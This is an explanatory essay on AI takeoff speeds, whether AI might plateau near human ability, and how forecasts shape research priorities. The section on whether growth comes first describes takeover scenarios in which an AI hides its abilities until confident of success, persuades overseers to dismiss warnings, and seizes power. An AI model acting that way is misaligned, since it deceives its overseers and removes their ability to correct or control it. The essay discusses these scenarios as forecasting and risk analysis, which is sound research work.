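# Gradual takeoff and levelling off near human ability: two views of AI progress and the research priorities drawn from them

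## What takeoff, plateau and human-level AI mean

Forecasters disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will improve and how far. Some expect gradual improvement, with weaker systems changing the world well before the strongest ones arrive. Some expect AI to stop improving, or nearly stop, once it is about as able as people are. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Researchers and funders use these claims to decide whether to focus now on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance, or on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

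Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. In a gradual takeoff, which older texts call a "slow takeoff", weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones exist. In a fast takeoff, far more capable systems appear before the world has changed much. In a human-level plateau, AI ability would stop rising, or rise very little, once it was near human ability. A plateau would rule out superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task.

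### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Both claims answer an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
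3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and the process repeats.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he also attached the proviso in step 6, which quotations often omit.

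In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as separate premises, so that critics could see exactly which ones to deny. He distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His equivalence premise holds that there will be AI, his extension premise that AI will soon lead to AI+, and his amplification premise that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, barring "defeaters" (disasters, a lack of motivation, or a deliberate decision to prevent these developments).

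The extension premise depends on how people first build AI. If they use a method they can readily improve, such as a learning algorithm, a better version should soon yield AI+. Copying a human brain in software would not be such a method, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought people would probably use an improvable method. He considered the objections that humans are already at a limit of possible intelligence, or that we happen to be unable to create anything more intelligent than ourselves, and found neither very plausible. Someone who expects a human-level plateau needs one of these arguments, or some other reason why progress should stall there.

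The amplification premise uses Good's own reasoning. The first AI+ exceeds its makers by some amount. If it can build a successor that exceeds it by at least that amount, and each successor can do the same, then enough repetitions will produce superintelligence. Each repetition depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regarded it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack.

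In his example of how it might fail, a 10% gain in one generation yields only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. At a steady 10% per generation, it would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. Machines design better machines in both cases, so recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) is compatible with a plateau. Whether progress levels off depends on how large a gain each step yields.

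Good's steps also contain no dates. Chalmers separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the designers run on the processors they design. Either could in principle happen without the other. If each doubling of processing speed takes the designers two years of work as they experience it, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings before then.

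*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), a philosopher's critique of the growth assumptions behind Good's conclusion, gives figures that show how much the timing can vary. Intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Few people would call the 350-year case an explosion, although intelligence eventually far exceeds the human level in all three.

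### Three ways of measuring a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a note by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). According to Thorstad, Bostrom argued that a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely.

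The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measure based on world output in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is slow, on his definition, if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. The definition sounds mild until one converts it into growth rates. An economy that grows at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

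| Annual growth in world output | Years to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 |
| 9% | 8.0 |
| 19% | 4.0 |
| 41% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

The modern world economy ordinarily grows about 3% a year. A "slow" takeoff, so called because the alternative is even more abrupt, requires growth to average 19% a year for four consecutive years, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Growth can accelerate steeply and the takeoff can still count as slow. Suppose the growth rate doubles every year, from 6.25% to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and then 100%. Output multiplies by 2.24 over the first four years, so it doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which meets Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff. If the growth rate instead triples every year until it reaches 100%, output rises by only about 56% over the four years before the final one, and the takeoff is fast.

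There is little historical precedent for a fast takeoff in this sense. AI Impacts checked whether past doublings of world output had always followed an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. The group found one apparent exception between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years without having first doubled over four thousand. It found a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output that far back are sparse, so these exceptions deserve less weight than the many later doublings that fit the pattern.

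Output is an imperfect measure of takeoff because it can lag well behind what AI can do. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely moves the total. If it begins at 1% of output and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows at 3%, total growth is about 12% in the first year, 83% in the second and over 400% in the third. By Christiano's measure, this is a fast takeoff, although the AI part has grown at the same rate throughout.

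Tom Davidson, a researcher at the philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, instead measured progress by the tasks AI could automate. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate 100% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary adjustments within a year if they treated this as a priority, and there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. The measure therefore includes tasks that firms could automate but haven't.

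Davidson conceded that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He estimated that 20% corresponded to about $10 trillion a year of extra world output, and that in 2023 AI could readily automate less than 1%. He had considered timing the rise in annual economic growth from 5% to 30% instead, but bottlenecks might delay the effect on output even if AI's abilities grew explosively. His own measure also has problems, because nobody has a good way to observe what share of tasks AI can perform and the economy keeps adding new ones.

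These measures cover different periods. Bostrom's runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, starting roughly where Davidson's stops. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought there was more disagreement about it. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he asked whether human-level AI will be "a bolt from the blue" or follow years of nearly as capable systems. His model's median estimate was about three years from 20% to 100%, and his best guess for the step from there to superintelligence was under a year. If that second step took several months, the same forecast would be a three-year takeoff by Davidson's measure and a moderate one by Bostrom's. By Christiano's, it could be fast or slow, depending on how quickly firms put the technology to use. People who disagree about whether takeoff will be slow may therefore be using different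 measures.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

Much of the confusion about takeoff comes from treating four questions as one: when AI will reach human level, how fast it will improve around that point, whether it will level off there, and how dangerous it will be.

Human-level AI could arrive late and still be followed by rapid progress. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, yet he thought it reasonable to expect the later steps to take only years. Evidence about when human-level AI will arrive may still be relevant to how fast takeoff will be. Davidson found that takeoff tends to be faster in his model when human-level AI is easier to build, partly because developers can then make much of the remaining progress by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. The arrival of human-level AI also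 doesn't settle whether progress continues. Thorstad granted for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubted the growth that is supposed to follow.

Davidson also forecasts a gradual takeoff without a plateau. AI takes over cognitive work in stages, and superintelligence follows within a year of the last stage. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the forecast in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than its neighbours but nobody would want to ski down. The comparison seems right. A curve without jumps gives people some warning, but how much they can do depends on how long the warning lasts.

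A plateau at Davidson's end point, where AI can replace all human cognitive work but no system is superintelligent, would not be safe. Davidson believed that by this stage there would very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity "if it wanted to". This was his judgement and not an output of his model, which cannot predict whether AI would have such aims or act on them. AI could have this power without superintelligence because a limit on each system's intelligence does not limit how many copies run at once or how fast they run. Chalmers excluded speed from his notion of intelligence, so AI could level off by his definition while a large population of machines did years of human work in days.

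Greater ability also doesn't always mean greater danger. Good's proviso describes a machine far beyond human level that remains under control, while a hiring system that discriminates does harm at a level of ability well below human, whichever forecast of takeoff is right.

### What counts as human level

"Human level" can refer to a wide range of ability. Chalmers's AI matches an average person, while his AI+ must exceed the most intelligent person alive, so the upper half of human ability lies between them. Davidson's end point uses a third standard, the human professional. A system that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers has passed the average person at that task but not the professional.

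Human-level AI is also hard to define because a machine's abilities vary between tasks. The online *Superintelligence Reading Group* on Bostrom's book pointed out that if the term means at least as good as people at every mental skill, the first such machine would in practice be much better than people at many skills by the time its weakest one caught up. The term could instead mean that a machine can compete with a person overall, with some abilities far above ours and others missing, but that is hard to define usefully. Defining it by the number of workers replaced gives odd results too. Almost everyone once worked in farming, so by that standard farm machinery might have reached human level long ago.

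A working definition of human-level AI is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a capable person. This allows for AI being better at some tasks than others, and any claim about a plateau should too. Chalmers showed that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It requires one capacity that can be used to improve itself, perhaps programming ability, and other capacities that rise with it. Whether each of those capacities would rise is an open question, and Chalmers thought the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy. AI might therefore level off near human ability in some kinds of work and go far past it in others.

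The choice of scale also matters, since the same progress can look like an explosion on one measure of intelligence and like steady growth on a logarithmic version of it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) thought an intelligence explosion might follow human-level AI fairly soon. They began a chapter on the subject with the writer Vernor Vinge's answer to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". How long computers would stay at that level depends partly on which humans they are compared with, and on which tasks.

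## 2008 to 2023: The case for a gradual takeoff

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks in blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single project would overtake the rest of the world. They called this scenario "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected the posts, along with a 2011 in-person debate between the two and a 2013 technical paper by Yudkowsky. Both sides of the later argument about gradual takeoff started from positions taken in this debate.

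### Many small innovations or one large one

Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of this scenario, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in the design of its AI and then improves the system very fast. Hanson thought innovations of that size were rare. Most progress in software comes in small pieces, and programmers mostly build with tools that many other teams also use.

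Hanson argued that a firm can do well out of one secret invention, but a nation's output depends on so many inventions that no single one matters much, and a nation that shut out other people's ideas would fall behind. Nations therefore grow more steadily than firms. He expected broadly capable AI to be more like a nation, since it would need a great many separate abilities. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2016), he again said he found a very sudden takeoff implausible because intelligence is complex. The funder's staff suggested that a few insights might produce an AI that was very good at learning, and that the learning could then supply the complexity.

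Yudkowsky replied with an argument from human evolution. Natural selection changes a species by adding genes a few at a time. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. He concluded that a fairly small change to the design of a mind can produce a very wide range of new abilities at once. *New report*, the announcement of his 2013 paper, lists the further questions he drew from this, including what the fossil record of human ancestors should look like if extra brainpower had brought diminishing returns. It also distinguishes a "local" explosion, confined to one project, from a "global" one, in which the whole economy advances together. Hanson's argument about shared innovations is mainly against the local kind.

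Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, wrote down a formula that helps to sort out the disagreement:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does all the design work, and optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential, and in the simplest case intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

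Yudkowsky expected optimization power to surge once an AI could work on its own design, and he took the human case as evidence that recalcitrance can be low. Hanson disputed this surge in optimization power because one project's design effort is tiny next to the rest of the world's. He also thought recalcitrance was high because intelligence has many parts, each of which would need its own improvements. Christiano, who took up the gradualist side in 2018, accepted that AI would add enormously to optimization power, but thought it would do so gradually, with weaker systems already doing part of the work. He saw no reason for recalcitrance to drop suddenly.

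### Christiano's argument

Christiano's 2018 essay argues roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse one would be nearly as useful, so it would raise economic growth and military strength by nearly as much.
3. Developers compete for profit and power, so they will build and use the worse version as soon as it is worth the cost.
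4. The world will therefore be changing very fast by the time the extremely capable AI exists.

The argument relies heavily on its third step. Suppose it makes sense to spend some amount training an AI that could take over the world. Then six months earlier, it almost certainly made sense for somebody to spend half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. A fast takeoff would require many investors to miss that opportunity. Christiano thought the history of technology supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

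Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021, then argued with Christiano live (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He was willing to grant the first step, in some sense, for almost any technology, but he disputed the second. He argued that a system can contain 19 of the 20 ideas a later system needs and still have far less than 95% of the later system's ability, and that 95% of the ability may have far less than 95% of the effect. As examples, he said that no earlier company had nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, and that no cryptocurrency did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin.

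Those two examples are weaker than they look because shops and currencies attract users partly by already having users, so a small lead can become a huge one without any jump in the technology. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that played the board game Go far better than earlier programs had, is a better example for him. Christiano answered that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field in which individual programmers had been setting the records, and that even this one was worth only a few years of progress. He thought nobody could do the same in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research.

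### Apes and humans

Christiano considered the jump from apes to humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. If the AI just before human-level AI is about as useful as a chimpanzee, it won't double the world economy. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander roughly converted the evolutionary timescale to AI. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. Alexander called the comparison very forced, but it would imply a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure.

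Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, and an ability that isn't being selected for can change suddenly when it becomes useful. AI developers, however, are trying to make useful systems. If a small change would make a product ten times better, they'll look for it and make it early, so large untapped gains shouldn't build up. Alexander compared the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to hire salespeople. Its sales jump from almost nothing to millions when it finally hires some, but few companies make that mistake.

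Yudkowsky agreed that selecting for general ability should change the shape of the curve somewhat. But evolution had not selected humans for building reactors either. It had selected them for chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, and the same brain turned out to work for physics and metallurgy. He argued that this shows a design with such breadth exists a short distance from one without it. Developers might produce useful but shallow systems first, and he thought the language model GPT-3 was one. But this wouldn't stop someone from finding the broader design before the shallow systems had transformed the economy.

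One way to make the dispute more precise is to ask what deliberate selection would have done to chimpanzees. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* proposes selecting moderately for the beginnings of culture for about 100,000 years, far less than the time separating chimpanzees from humans. Christiano's answer holds only if a change of that size would produce large gains. The essay also describes a thought experiment in which monkeys are selected for progress towards a technological civilisation until they reach one, and slightly favours the view that their progress would be about as sudden as ours was.

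Nobody can run that experiment. The human case shows that modest changes to a brain can produce a large jump in ability, but it is a single case, and evolution resembles neither a research laboratory nor the training of a neural network. Alexander was persuaded that it shouldn't count for much, which seems fair.

### A missing insight

A second argument for fast takeoff is that AI lacks some key insight, and that ability will rise sharply when somebody finds it. Christiano thought this pattern was uncommon in the history of technology, and he asked his opponents for their best examples of it. Earlier applications of AI, which he took as the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on single insights.

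Yudkowsky's examples of sudden progress were nuclear fission, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. AlphaFold 2, the second version of DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did far better than specialists had expected. Yudkowsky and Christiano could test their disagreement about the transformer with measurements. If the transformer was a missing insight, graphs of performance against model size should jump where researchers adopted it. Christiano expected no large jump and thought the gain from transformers was modest compared with that from making models bigger, though he admitted that he had only one good graph in mind.

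The underlying disagreement was about investors. Christiano's argument assumes that somebody will have put serious money into every profitable route to advanced AI well before it arrives. Yudkowsky thought research rarely works that way. Spending on the Wright brothers' aircraft was a tiny part of all spending on transport. Many firms were investing in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team of fifteen people with a large company's computers was building a similar program. He thought someone could still spend $1 billion on the decisive method before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

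Christiano conceded part of this. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research and development went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He estimated spending at around $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. A smooth rise to that level would make a neglected billion-dollar route less likely, though it could hardly rule one out.

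### Thresholds

A third group of arguments concerns thresholds, such as universality, the point at which a system can keep learning on its own, given enough time, up to any level of ability. An AI just below this threshold might stall while one just above it kept improving. Christiano replied that designers would cross it early. If universality is very useful, they'll accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first universal AI will be weak. Yudkowsky found that "very plausibly true" but insufficient, because someone could then give the weak system a hundred times more computing power. He saw nothing in the argument to guarantee that the next few years would be uneventful enough for the economy to double first.

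Christiano also discussed the idea that understanding "clicks", so that a system goes from grasping little to grasping nearly everything. He said he didn't yet understand the argument for this. Yudkowsky said this wasn't his argument, and that he was claiming that once a system has a common core of mental skills, those skills carry over to subjects that weren't in its training.

The threshold that matters most in this debate is self-improvement. Christiano argued that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to nuclear chain reactions, in which each neutron leads on average to some number of new neutrons. The reaction dies out if that number is 0.999, but grows until something stops it if the number is 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by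 about the same factor, although the two numbers differ by only 0.2 percent. By this analogy, a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by only a month, or an hour.

The analogy is less favourable to him if the pile has an outside source of neutrons. A pile that can't yet sustain itself multiplies a steady supply of neutrons by 1 / (1 − *k*), where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The supply is doubled when *k* is 0.5, multiplied by ten at 0.9, and by a hundred at 0.99. Human researchers play the role of the outside source for AI. If AI's contributions feed back into research in a similar way, progress should speed up noticeably, well before AI could continue without people. How much warning this gives in calendar time depends on how fast *k* rises, which can't be inferred from the analogy.

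Christiano described much the same process in the live exchange. At some point, AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive. The next doubling may take six months, and the one after that three months. He expected AI to overtake human researchers once it was about as fast as they were, before it could double its ability in ten seconds. But he thought a very sudden takeoff would be likely if people refused to use AI for research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds.

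### What the two sides predicted

Yudkowsky claimed that events had surprised people who thought like Hanson, and cited AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. He said he had been wrong too, because AI had moved faster between 2015 and 2020 than even he had argued in 2008. Christiano replied that anyone who wants credit for predictions must make them in advance.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet and mostly failed. Christiano thought Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, was not yet useful, and he forecast that its income would start below $10 million a year and roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if Codex either stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. They came closest to a bet on world economic growth. Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if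 AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, though it was also possible under his own view.

The terms favoured neither of them. Yudkowsky's version of fast takeoff allows almost any course of events until shortly before the end, so years of ordinary progress can't refute it and count only mildly against it. Christiano's view is easier to refute, which is a virtue, but smooth progress in the 2020s would still leave open what happens when AI does most AI research. According to Alexander, Christiano himself still gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

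*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also describes a change in vocabulary over these years, from asking whether progress would be fast or slow to asking whether it would be continuous. The newer wording makes it easier to describe Christiano's view, in which progress is continuous and eventually very fast. But continuity in one measure doesn't guarantee it in another. Alexander imagined an AI whose intelligence triples every year on some scale that nobody can yet measure. Someone publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

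### How often technologies jump

Both sides were picking examples that suited them, which Alexander called "reference class tennis". Christiano could cite chess programs and ships, and Yudkowsky could cite bombs and aeroplanes. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace of AI Impacts announced a list of the reasons people had given for expecting a jump near human-level AI. She found none of them very compelling, but suspected she was missing something because so many thoughtful people expected a local takeoff.

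AI Impacts also searched the history of technology for discontinuities and published the results in 2020. Its researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record for a bridge's span had been rising by a metre a year and a new bridge beat it by 101 metres, the jump counted as about 100 years of progress beyond the trend. They found their cases largely by asking people to suggest inventions that might have been discontinuous, then collected data on the measures those inventions had affected, which gave them 38 trends.

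Ten events each produced a jump of more than a hundred years that didn't depend on a doubtful reading of the data. They included the first nuclear weapons (in explosive power for a given weight), the 1858 steamship *Great Eastern* (in ship size), and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. Over the periods covered, each trend averaged about one such jump per thousand years.

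At that rate, the chance of a jump in a given trend over thirty years would be about 3%. Since the researchers sought out suspected discontinuities, the rate for an ordinary technology is probably lower. This supports Christiano's view that large jumps are unusual, but the jumps they found rule out the stronger claim that none happen, and nuclear weapons show that a single jump can matter a great deal.

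Some of the jumps hardly count against his argument, which is about measures that people are competing and paying to improve. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was far larger than any earlier ship but was a commercial failure. But the survey can't show which measure of AI would matter, or whether a smooth rise in that measure would have smooth effects.

The technologies in the survey also did not do their own research. Yudkowsky had made this point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If the chip designers were minds running a million times faster than ours, they could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange to expect the next doubling to take the usual year and a half. Alexander agreed, but noted that something other than thinking would then become the main constraint. Predicting how much progress would speed up requires a model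 of both the feedback and the constraints.

### Davidson's model

Davidson built one in the 2023 report that he wrote for Open Philanthropy. Its central quantity is "effective compute", which measures how much training a developer can give an AI system. Effective compute is the product of three inputs:

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

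If better algorithms let developers get the same result from half as much computation, their effective compute has doubled. Davidson assumed that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and that better software reduces the amount needed. His best guess was that training AI that can perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can perform 20% of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

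The length of the takeoff depends on how fast developers cross that gap. Davidson first estimated this assuming human effort alone. Effective compute in the largest training run would at first grow about fivefold a year, then more slowly once that run used a large share of the world's AI chips. At an average of half an order of magnitude per year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. Accounting for the bottlenecks more carefully raised the estimate to about twelve years.

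He then added AI's own contribution to AI progress. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI performs more of the tasks involved in improving software, designing chips and producing everything else. Software and chips therefore improve faster, and a richer economy can spend more on training. The next training run is larger and produces AI that can do still more tasks, and the cycle repeats. This feedback is limited because each further improvement in software or hardware takes more research than the last, and because the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the benefit from those it can. With his best guesses for the inputs, the feedback shortened the takeoff from twelve years to five.

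Davidson was unsure of nearly every input, so he also ran the model many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median fell to about three years. One reason is that the gap can't be larger than the whole distance from today's systems to human-level AI, which excludes the largest gaps whenever human-level AI is easy to build. Another is that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. He then adjusted the results by judgement to allow for sudden jumps that the model leaves out and for delays in training and using new systems. The figures are conditional on AI being able to do all cognitive tasks by 2100.

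| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Years in the model | Years in Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

His own estimate therefore gives takeoff about a 10% chance of lasting little more than three months, about a 25% chance of lasting under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten. His adjustments hardly moved the median, but they made both very short and very long takeoffs more likely.

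The model is better evidence of how fast a gradual takeoff would be than of whether takeoff will be gradual. It assumes that ability improves continuously as research accumulates, and that developers reach human level by enlarging and refining existing methods. Someone who thinks human-level AI requires an insight that researchers don't yet have rejects both assumptions and can ignore the result. The model also leaves out training data, which might run short.

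### Whether growth would come first

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected to the way gradualists measured takeoff. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that the date to care about is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point might come years before or years after world output starts to grow faster. Better AI would cause both, but through different abilities and with different delays, so he saw no reason for them to coincide.

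He gave several ways the point of no return could come first. The skills needed to win power in politics or war might be easier to automate than the skills needed to run an economy, and automating them might take fewer machines. A system that costs $1 million a day to run could be worth the price to a political faction long before it was cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. Rival states might keep their best AI secret rather than sell it. AI tools for persuasion might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer deal with the problem. An AI with bad aims might not have to defeat anyone if it could persuade those in charge that the people warning about it were too paranoid.

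Yudkowsky took a similar view in 2021, expecting ordinary growth of about 5% a year until the world suddenly ended. He thought regulation would keep AI out of most industries. An AI able to drive cars might exist for years before governents allowed it on the road, but an AI that seized power would not wait for approval. He also thought that an AI with something to hide would conceal its abilities until it was confident of success, which would keep output low when a warning was most needed.

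Kokotajlo's historical precedent was the European conquests. By 1700, on his reading, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this. World growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. The precedent shows that power can shift decisively before total output starts growing faster. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the conquests took centuries and Europe's advantage came from ships, guns and disease rather than from a technology that could be copied at once across the economy. Kokotajlo also reported, and took seriously, an objection to the precedent from Christiano.

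Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, added an economic reason to expect delay. Major technologies such as the steam engine and the computer forced firms to reorganise at great expense, and output can even fall while they do. Output is therefore a less reliable early warning, whatever one thinks about AI seizing power.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products had. A company could deploy a new system and profit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful, but they didn't significantly change his own mind.

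## 2015 to 2019: Fairness research becomes a rival priority

Some AI researchers thought the speed of a future takeoff deserved little attention. From 2015 on, several argued publicly that the field should work on the problems AI was already causing or soon would cause. Some predicted that superintelligence was very far off, while others appealed to a duty to the people AI was harming at the time. If that prediction proved wrong, only the argument from duty would still hold.

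### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known forecast in a February 2015 interview. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he explains that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few centuries, and crowding there might then be a pressing issue, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet.

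Ng also offered some evidence that human-level AI was distant. Translation systems had already been trained on nearly all the available parallel English and Chinese text, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That may have been right, but it didn't mean human-level AI was centuries away. Two years later, Google researchers introduced the transformer in a paper about translation.

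In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper on how AI researchers choose their priorities, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) read Ng's Mars comparison mainly as doubt that anyone can work productively on advanced AI yet. This doubt could be justified even if human-level AI were twenty years away, but researchers would then have a strong reason to look for useful work. Mars colonists would also see overcrowding coming for generations, whereas how much warning people get from AI depends on the speed of takeoff, which Ng didn't discuss.

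In a Quora answer that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng complained that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He wanted them to address job displacement, and did not argue for work on bias. Two years later, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported that he was still making the same comparison and naming job displacement as the alternative.

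### Crawford, Calo and the harms of systems in use

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, argued for work on bias in a June 2016 *New York Times* article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She called worries about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", a phrase that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote as an example of a common criticism. She pointed out that the people voicing these worries most loudly were affluent white men, who had little to fear from the systems then in use, while those systems already threatened people who faced discrimination.

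Crawford's argument rests on duty and does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. But the word "distraction" implies that discrimination and superintelligence compete for attention, and that superintelligence deserves less of it. Someone who thought superintelligence was ten years away could accept everything she wrote about discrimination and still disagree about how to divide that attention.

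Crawford and Calo (2016) developed the case in *Nature* that October, after helping to organise White House workshops on AI. They argued that hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI, yet researchers had no agreed way to assess its lasting effects on people. Companies mostly fixed problems after a public complaint. Methods for designing human values into a product usually assumed that it would be built, so they were little help in deciding whether it should be. Thought experiments about robot takeovers, or about whom a driverless car should kill, left out wider questions, such as whether money spent on such cars would do more good in public transport.

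They proposed "social-systems analysis", which traces a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. One of their examples was a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most patients, but it recommended sending home people with asthma, who were at high risk. The hospital had always sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who had needed further care. An analyst who looked only at the model and its data could easily miss this, because the cause was a hospital policy.

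This case also rests on a duty to test AI systems, which is equally strong under any forecast of AI progress. Crawford and Calo mention that many AI researchers think it is too early to worry about a singularity, but only to point out that the same researchers are happy to see barely tested systems used in hospitals and courts.

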